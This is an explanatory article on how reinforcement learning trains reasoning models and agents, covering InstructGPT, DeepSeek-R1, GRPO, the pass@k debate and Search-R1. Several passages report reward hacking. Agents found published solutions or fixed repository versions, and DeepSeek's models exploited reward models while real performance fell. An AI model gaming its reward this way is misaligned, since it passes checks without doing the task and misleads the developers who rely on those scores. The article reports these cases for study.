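# Reinforcement learning, reasoning models and the tasks AI agents can complete

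## Reasoning models, reinforcement learning and agents

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants generate their output this way, one token at a time. Since late 2024, the companies that build these models have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The resulting models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers now give them tasks that take dozens or hundreds of actions.

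### What pre-training produces

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token. They run a very large corpus, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model can reproduce grammar, facts, programming languages and many worked solutions to mathematics problems.

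But the likely continuation of a prompt is often no use to the person who typed it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a mismatch between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user asks GPT-3, a base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might continue with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the user's request were one line on a web page.

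In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, on a standard set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right 42% of the time. They then fixed the first two tokens of every response, the first being a full stop with a blank line and the second "Okay", and let the model write the rest. Accuracy rose to 78% without any change to the model.

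This happens because Olmo's developers mixed synthetic reasoning traces (machine-written workings) into a late part of the training text, and 83% of those traces open with "Okay". A response that starts with "Okay" therefore tends to continue like a worked solution, while one that starts with "Answer" tends to stop after a short answer. To check that this association was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that late text and repeated a shortened version of the training. Accuracy on responses that opened with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

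So a base model can often work through a problem, but whether it does depends on how its response begins. Forcing a particular opening also helps less on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a base model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American examination for the strongest high-school mathematicians. The model solved 10.0% of them on a single try and 13.2% when forced to open with "Alright". After reinforcement learning, it solved 19.3%. Researchers still dispute whether the training teaches new abilities or mostly brings out old ones, and a later section covers the evidence.

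### Reinforcement learning on one sum

Countdown is a number puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Researchers like it for small experiments because, according to *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), success depends more on problem-solving than on mathematical knowledge.

Suppose the numbers are 6, 7 and 8 and the target is 50. The training software gives the model this puzzle four times. Because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, the four attempts differ. A short program works out each answer and scores it. The scores below follow the rule from an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), where a correct answer earns 0.9 and the correct layout earns 0.1. All four attempts have the correct layout.

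| Attempt | Result | Score | Score minus the average (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6 + 7) × 8 | 104 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| 7 × 8 − 6 | 50 | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| 6 × 8 + 7 | 55 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| 6 × 7 + 8 | 50 | 1.0 | +0.45 |

Now the software changes the model. For each attempt it computes the small shift in the parameters that would make that exact sequence of tokens more probable, multiplies the shift by the number in the last column, and averages the results. In symbols,

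$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i-b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s)$$

where *s* is the puzzle, *aᵢ* is the *i*-th of *N* attempts, *Rᵢ* is its score, *b* is the baseline (here the average), and π is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes that attempt. The formula is the core of REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat as the foundation of the later algorithms. GRPO, which the section on DeepSeek-R1 explains, is one of these.

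One update makes the model only slightly more likely to write 7 × 8 − 6, which helps very little. Repeating the procedure over thousands of puzzles reinforces the habits that successful attempts share, such as checking a result and trying another combination when it misses the target, so the model uses them more often in general. The reward does not score those habits directly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that models under this kind of training "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans".

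If all four attempts had failed, every score would have equalled the average, the last column would have held only zeros, and the model would not have changed. Barber and Denain heard a practical version of this rule when they gathered views for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them. Several wanted tasks on which the current model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might drop a task when the success rate reaches about 70% and move on to harder ones.

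The gains from training also depend on the starting model. In the *Cognitive Behaviors* experiments, two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, improved by markedly different amounts after training on Countdown.

### Human preferences and verifiable rewards

For several years, companies mainly wanted reinforcement learning for tasks such as explaining the Moon landing to a child, which a program can't mark the way it can mark a Countdown answer. OpenAI said in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that it used people's preferences as the reward because the problems were subjective and simple automatic metrics didn't fully capture them.

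Ouyang and colleagues did this in three steps. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict how much the contractors would like any response. Finally, they trained GPT-3 further with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's prediction as the score. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. OpenAI saw the process mainly as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training.

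The weakness is that the score is itself a guess. *Tulu 3* (2024), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a simpler arrangement, under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The team kept the rest of the machinery and swapped the reward model for a checking program. The training maximises the average of

$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

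where *v* is 10 if response *y* to prompt *x* is correct and 0 if it isn't. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. The team used about 30,000 prompts: school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and instructions whose constraints a program can check.

The first results were modest. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion one stayed at 93.5%. On MATH, a harder test, they gained 1.7 and 0.7 points, respectively. Adding the reward model's scores to the program's score made the results noisier. When the team set β low and let the model drift far, its average score across all the benchmarks usually dropped.

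Verifiable rewards work only where somebody can write a checker. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists creative writing and open-ended dialogue as open problems for this reason, and notes that a score of 1 or 0 gives no partial credit. One way round this is to use rubric rewards, where a grading model marks work against written criteria (see the section on office work). The survey also claims that a model can't trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. That is about right for proof checkers but too optimistic for most other checkers, because a program tests only what its writer thought to test. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers didn't intend, as their top worry. One described models that search for a published solution, or look up later versions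 of a code repository in which the bug is already fixed.

### OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the model that started the current wave of reasoning models. Its central feature was the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Users could already get older models to write one with an instruction like "think step by step", but OpenAI trained o1's chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 had learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and switch approach when one wasn't working.

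On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI also plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the computing power used in training and, in a separate chart, against the computing power used in answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both charts, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power. Still, the ability to get a better answer from a finished model by letting it work longer was new and commercially important.

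More attempts per problem also raised o1's score, to 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

These were OpenAI's own measurements, mostly at the highest-compute setting, and the company did not publish its training recipe. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary instead. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day, to GPT-4o on data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. Other developers quickly released reasoning models of their own. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that by the end of 2025 reasoning had become a signature feature of models from nearly every other major laboratory.

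### An agent fixes a bug

o1 in that announcement mostly answered questions. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* uses a bug fix as its example, and the details below are filled in for illustration. A developer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a fault in the part of a program that checks passwords. Passwords that end in a space fail.

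The harness, the program around the model, receives the request and sends it to the model with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model writes some brief reasoning, then a command in a fixed format to open the password file. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that a marker at the end of the command makes the model stop generating. The harness runs the command, adds the contents of the file to the text so far, and starts the model again on the longer text.

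The model's second action is to run the existing tests, and one fails. Third, it edits the file, deleting a line that strips spaces from the ends of passwords. Fourth, it runs the tests again. The failing test now passes, but an automatic style checker flags a leftover piece of code. The model removes that code in its fifth action and runs the tests again in its sixth, and everything passes. It then writes a short message to the developer with no command in it, and the loop ends.

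The environment is the software outside the model and the harness that the agent acts on, which here includes the files, the operating system and the tests. The complete record from the request to the last message is one rollout. A Countdown attempt is also a rollout, though a very short one. The model does the reasoning, while the harness executes commands, manages permissions and, on long jobs, may condense earlier steps so that the text doesn't exceed what the model can take in. An agent's score therefore depends on both, and the same model can do better or worse in a different harness.

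To train on this task, a developer adds a grader, which is code that scores the final state of the environment. In Barber and Denain's description, the task starts from a repository with failing tests, and the grader runs the tests after the agent has finished. The agent's closing message doesn't affect the score. In an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The training software runs many rollouts of the same task, each in its own copy of the environment so that one attempt's edits can't affect another, and then updates the model much as in the Countdown example.

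However, longer tasks make it harder to work out which actions deserve credit or blame for the result, a problem called credit assignment. The Countdown score applied to a line of arithmetic, but the score for a bug fix arrives after six actions, and the score for a larger job arrives after hundreds, some useful and some wasted.

Researchers who compare agents usually measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person, because time, unlike a count of actions or lines of code, can be used to compare tasks as different as fixing a bug, making a spreadsheet and breaking into a network. The research organisation METR uses these timings to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

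The cases in the following sections show how the training works, in enough detail that a reader could follow a real run, and how far it has spread from mathematics into search, coding, office work, network security and AI research. They also show how agents compare with skilled people on tasks that take those people hours or days.

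## How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from checkable answers

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. Four months after o1's announcement, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the resulting model under an open licence. The paper covers two models, both built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. It trained R1, the model it meant people to use, by alternating between reinforcement learning and imitation of example answers.

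### R1-Zero

Developers usually teach a base model to imitate example answers before any reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The DeepSeek team skipped that step for R1-Zero. It suspected that human examples would hold the model back, partly because people's written solutions tend to leave out where they checked a step or changed their approach.

The model received each problem in a short template with instructions to write the reasoning first and then the answer, each between markers. The template gave no advice about how to reason. In mathematics, a program compared the final number or expression with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it ran the code against test cases. The team added an equally weighted format reward for placing the reasoning between its markers.

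The mathematics data contained 26,000 problems, ranging from regional contests to international Olympiads. The team left out proofs because a program could not easily check them. It also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long training runs.

At each training step, R1-Zero attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for around 198 hours. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $202,000, excluding pre-training and assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

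R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the team took the most common of several sampled answers to each problem. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek had tried to remove test questions from the training text by deleting passages that shared a run of ten words or word-parts with them, but admitted that this filter would have missed paraphrased questions.

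The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favor length. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its working from the start. The team counted ten such words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. As in the Countdown example, the most likely explanation is that attempts that included some checking were right more often.

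The model learned to reason at length without examples, but its developers set the maximum length of its answers. At step 8,200 they doubled that limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. The word "wait", nearly absent early on, began to spike at about the same time, after step 8,000. DeepSeek attributed the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation, which slightly overstates the model's role.

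### GRPO, step by step

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In that paper, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

GRPO replaced an older method called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO needs a second network, the value model, which predicts the final score of a half-finished answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes up a lot of memory. Predicting the score is also close to impossible when a chain of thought may run for thousands of tokens and then reverse its conclusion. GRPO drops the value model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question.

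First, the current model writes a group of *G* answers to a question, and the checker gives each one a reward *r*. The software then turns each reward into an advantage, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two right attempts together push as hard in one direction as the six wrong ones do in the other. The same sum for other groups of eight gives:

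| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight. A single right answer among eight gets the strongest upward push in the table.

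Next, the software adjusts the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

Here *q* is the question and *oᵢ* is the *i*-th answer. The ratio ρ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older version that wrote it. In practice, the software computes this ratio token by token. The ratio matters because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and then made 16 updates from them, so by the later updates the model differed slightly from the version that had written the answers.

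The clip keeps the model from changing too much in response to one batch. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the updates so far have made a right answer 1.5 times as probable. The unclipped product is 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.60 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The formula takes the smaller, so raising that answer's probability further doesn't increase the objective. If the updates have instead made a wrong answer 1.5 times as probable, the products are −0.87 and −0.69. The formula now takes the unclipped −0.87, so training still pushes that answer's probability down at full strength.

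In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which allows the ratio to reach 11 before the clip has any effect. The lower limit becomes −9, which has no effect because a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative. The team found that a tighter clip cut off the learning signal for many tokens, and that a looser one could make training unstable.

The last term is the penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek estimated the drift as *x* − log *x* − 1, where *x* is the answer's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 when the current model is twice as likely to write the answer, and 0.31 when it is half as likely. With β at 0.001, the penalty was light. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so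 the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it could eventually move.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs fewer computing resources. On the MATH task, DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was left at the default, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

### Why the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard

As in the Countdown example, the model learns nothing about a problem when every attempt in a group gets the same score. In GRPO, the standard deviation of such a group is 0, and the software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Every advantage is then 0, leaving only the drift penalty in the formula.

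This makes the choice of problems very important. With 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail all 16 in about 72% of groups. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, it will fail all 16 in about 98% of groups, and nearly all the computing power spent on the question is wasted. This is why some laboratory staff wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2–3%. Larger groups help, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per prompt than other methods, because GRPO can only judge an attempt against the others in its group.

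### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chain of thought was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

The team first had R1-Zero answer several thousand prompts and kept the answers that were both correct and readable. Human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote the reasoning in a more natural, first-person style, and the team trained DeepSeek-V3-Base to imitate the result. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on checkable problems. To stop it from mixing languages, they added to the reward the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language.

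In the third stage, the team used that model to write many solutions, kept only the correct ones, and combined about 600,000 of them with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual answers and other general tasks. It then trained a model to imitate this collection. According to DeepSeek's own settings, this training started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, although the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it as continuing from the previous stage. The fourth stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts, with reward models for helpfulness and safety used only in the last 400 steps.

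DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. In the table, Codeforces is a programming contest site whose ratings work like chess ratings. IF-Eval measures whether answers follow format instructions, and ArenaHard uses a GPT-4 model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | Last stage of training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1444 | 46.6% | 53.6% |
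| Dev1 | Imitating the cleaned-up reasoning | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, checkable problems | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| Dev3 | Imitating 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning, all prompts | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3% | 92.3% |

R1 roughly matched o1, which scored 79.2% on the same AIME and had a Codeforces rating of 2061. Making the model pleasant to use lowered some of its scores. R1 scored 78.8% on China's national high school olympiad for 2024, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored about four points lower than R1-Zero.

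The team deliberately trained with reward models only briefly. When it trained for longer against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while results on Codeforces fell, which is reward hacking. The whole project after pre-training, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000 under DeepSeek's assumptions.

The Dev1 row is the most informative about what reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on the AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. Imitating a few thousand examples raised its score to 59.0%. That increase is about 70% of R1-Zero's entire gain. The data set was far too small to teach much mathematics, so most of the mathematics was probably already in the base model.

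### Does the training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this argument with a much more systematic test. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model gets *c* attempts right out of *n*, the estimate for one problem is

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

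If a model gets two of eight answers right, its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@4 is 79%. Pass@1 is meant to measure how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@k at a very large *k* is meant to measure whether it can solve the problem at all. If reinforcement learning teaches new skills, the trained model should score higher than the base model on both.

The researchers compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly with GRPO. On the hardest tests, they allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for contest programming and problems with diagrams.

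They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training. The Omni-MATH column is for 821 olympiad-style problems that the researchers held out from training.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
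| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the two models are nearly level at 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tried five other algorithms, and three of the six did slightly better than the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts. These figures therefore don't support the claim that the base model always does better. The decline at 256 attempts with further training is clearer, at about five points on Omni-MATH, while pass@1 kept rising.

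The researchers also listed which problems each model could solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one stretch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model given a thousand attempts could guess the right one. To test for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found at least one sound chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge for the base model, and for four of six for the trained model. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that luck doesn't explain how many problems the base model can solve.

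When a 7-billion-parameter model instead learned by imitating R1's reasoning, its pass@k rose above the base model's at every *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model can learn new patterns of reasoning from a stronger teacher, while reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, only made existing patterns more frequent. DeepSeek's paper is closer to this view than the term "self-evolution" suggests. According to the paper, pre-training on large amounts of mathematics and code enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picks out the good ones.

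One reason for caution is that the experiments were much smaller than R1-Zero's training. The 450-step run used about 460,000 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model, while R1-Zero's training used more than ten times as many attempts and a model almost a hundred times as large. Yue and colleagues found that using 32 attempts per question instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, and they left open whether a larger training run could overtake the base model. They also suggested that agents, which get feedback from an environment over several turns, might learn things that a model answering in one go does not.

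*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum. In a curriculum, developers choose or order the problems by difficulty. If the claim holds up, the ceiling that Yue and colleagues found comes partly from the training method.

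*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends the test to agents and defines two possible effects of training. Training expands capability if the trained agent solves a problem that the base agent can't solve with any number of tries. It improves efficiency if both can solve a problem but the trained agent does so more often. Taken literally, the first definition is almost impossible to meet, because a language model gives every token some probability. With unlimited tries and no cut-off on unlikely tokens, it would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledged this and argued for the claim that matters, that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts.

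On long tasks the two effects also become hard to tell apart. Suppose a task has 100 steps and every one must go right. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about twice in ten billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it about 13% of the time. The first agent was able to do every step, but no realistic number of attempts would have been enough for it to finish the task. Even on short problems, a right answer that turns up once in 256 tries is useful only to someone who can recognise it.

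Average scores show how much of the result depends on the training before reinforcement learning, though they can't settle the question. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 14 million examples, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 9.7% to 56.0%. GRPO on mathematics problems then raised it to 77.7%. GRPO on instruction-following alone, with no mathematics problems, still raised it to 67.8%. That gain is easier to explain as better use of what the model had already learned than as new mathematical knowledge.

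For short problems and small models, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Nobody has published the same comparison for a model of R1's size or for the largest models of 2026.

### Mathematics in late 2026

The AIME is now too easy to separate the best models, so researchers have moved to harder tests such as FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times, and the share it had solved at least once levelled off below 50%. All the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57% across all their runs, and Epoch guessed that the total would stay below 70% even if those runs were repeated indefinitely.

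Newer models went well past that ceiling. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for that model and called Tier 4 saturated. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which relays Epoch's data, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that began on 29 September. These last runs used a second version of the problem set, so the rise from 13% can't be measured exactly. OpenAI credits Astra to both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and a later section discusses how much each contributes.

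OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions in the older version. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had held back, the opposite of what we would expect if the access had helped, though Epoch did not consider the difference statistically significant.

Every Tier 4 problem has a known solution, but the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* were unsolved as of August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. DeepSeek left problems of this kind out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to grade them. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. AI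 systems had already settled several other open problems before Bloom made his selection, so the list excludes those that were easiest for them.

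## How search agents learn to act over many steps

R1-Zero's training problems contained everything the model needed to solve them. Many practical questions depend instead on facts that a model never learned or misremembers, so it has to search, read the result and decide what to search for next. Search is a good first example of training an agent because the model has only one kind of action, sending a query, and a program can still check the final answer.

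### One rollout of Search-R1

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to use a search engine that returned three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers prompted the model to reason whenever it received new information, and to write any query between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They limited each attempt to four actions, including the answer.

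One question asked for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. For comparison, the team had also trained a model by reinforcement learning without search. That version assumed the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The model with search did the following:

1. It reasoned that it had to identify the singer and searched for "Curious fragrance information". A passage named Britney Spears.
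2. It searched for "Britney Spears birthplace". A passage gave McComb, Mississippi.
3. It searched for "McComb, Mississippi location" and received a description of the city.
4. It answered "McComb, Mississippi".

After each query, the harness ran the search and added the passages to the text, as in the bug-fixing example. At the end, a program gave a reward of 1 because the answer exactly matched the reference. Any other answer would have received 0, and the queries were not scored separately.

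The third search was unnecessary. The model seems to have been confused, because it had just stated the birthplace when it wrote "I need to find out which city and state that is". Jin and colleagues instead interpret the search as the model verifying its conclusion. Another search would have left no action for the answer.

### Training only on what the model wrote

The model wrote only part of the finished rollout. The rest is text from Wikipedia, including a list of the perfume's ingredients. If the training software treated every token alike, the model would become more likely to write text like this after a right answer and less likely after a wrong one, and neither change would help it search.

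Jin and colleagues therefore left the retrieved tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Written as an objective to maximise, the formula for one rollout is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_{t} I_t\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where *Iₜ* is 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one. The rest is the clipped objective from R1's training, applied token by token. The model still reads the passages, and they still affect what it writes next. The software simply never adjusts the model for having "written" them. With this mask, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of test questions correctly on average, compared with 34.3% without it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30.3% and 26.2%.

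The single score at the end still has to train every query. Jin and colleagues mostly used PPO, which relies on a value model, also called a critic. With their settings, the advantage of each token works out to

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where *R* is the final score and *V(sₜ)* is the critic's prediction just before the model wrote the token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at the start, 0.5 once the model has read that the singer is Britney Spears, and 0.9 once it has read her birthplace. If the answer is right, the first query gets an advantage of +0.7, the second +0.5 and the answer +0.1. If the model reads the birthplace and then writes the wrong city, the same steps get −0.3, −0.5 and −0.9, so the answer takes most of the blame. GRPO would give every token in the rollout the same advantage.

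### How much the training helped

Jin and colleagues trained on two sets of questions and tested on seven. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models. Natural Questions contains mostly simple factual questions, while the questions in HotpotQA and Bamboogle require combining facts. Bamboogle was not in the training data.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Average of all seven |
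|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, no search | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7% | 24.2% | 29.6% | 27.6% |
| One automatic search before answering | 34.9% | 29.9% | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| Instructions to search, no training | 15.1% | 18.7% | 29.6% | 20.6% |
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 43.3% | 43.2% | 43.1% |

The untrained model that could search whenever it chose did worse on average than a model given the results of one automatic search. Search-R1 did better than both, so the model needed training to use a search engine well. During training, Search-R1 gradually searched more often, although it was not directly rewarded for searching.

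The paper's headline improvement of 41% is relative. The absolute gain over the automatic search is about 13 points, and the model still got more than half the questions wrong under exact matching. The gains were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter models. The better of two trained versions averaged 32.5%, against 27.0% for the automatic search. On Bamboogle, that version scored 26.4%, while an untrained model instructed to search scored 32.0%.

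PPO and GRPO also performed more similarly than the best result, 43.1%, suggests. GRPO was about one point ahead in three of four comparisons, but PPO was eight points ahead in the fourth, where it scored 43.1%. GRPO learned faster, but its reward sometimes collapsed late in training.

### What changes when a task has many steps

Search-R1's attempts were short, and it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes how training changes when agents work for longer in less orderly environments.

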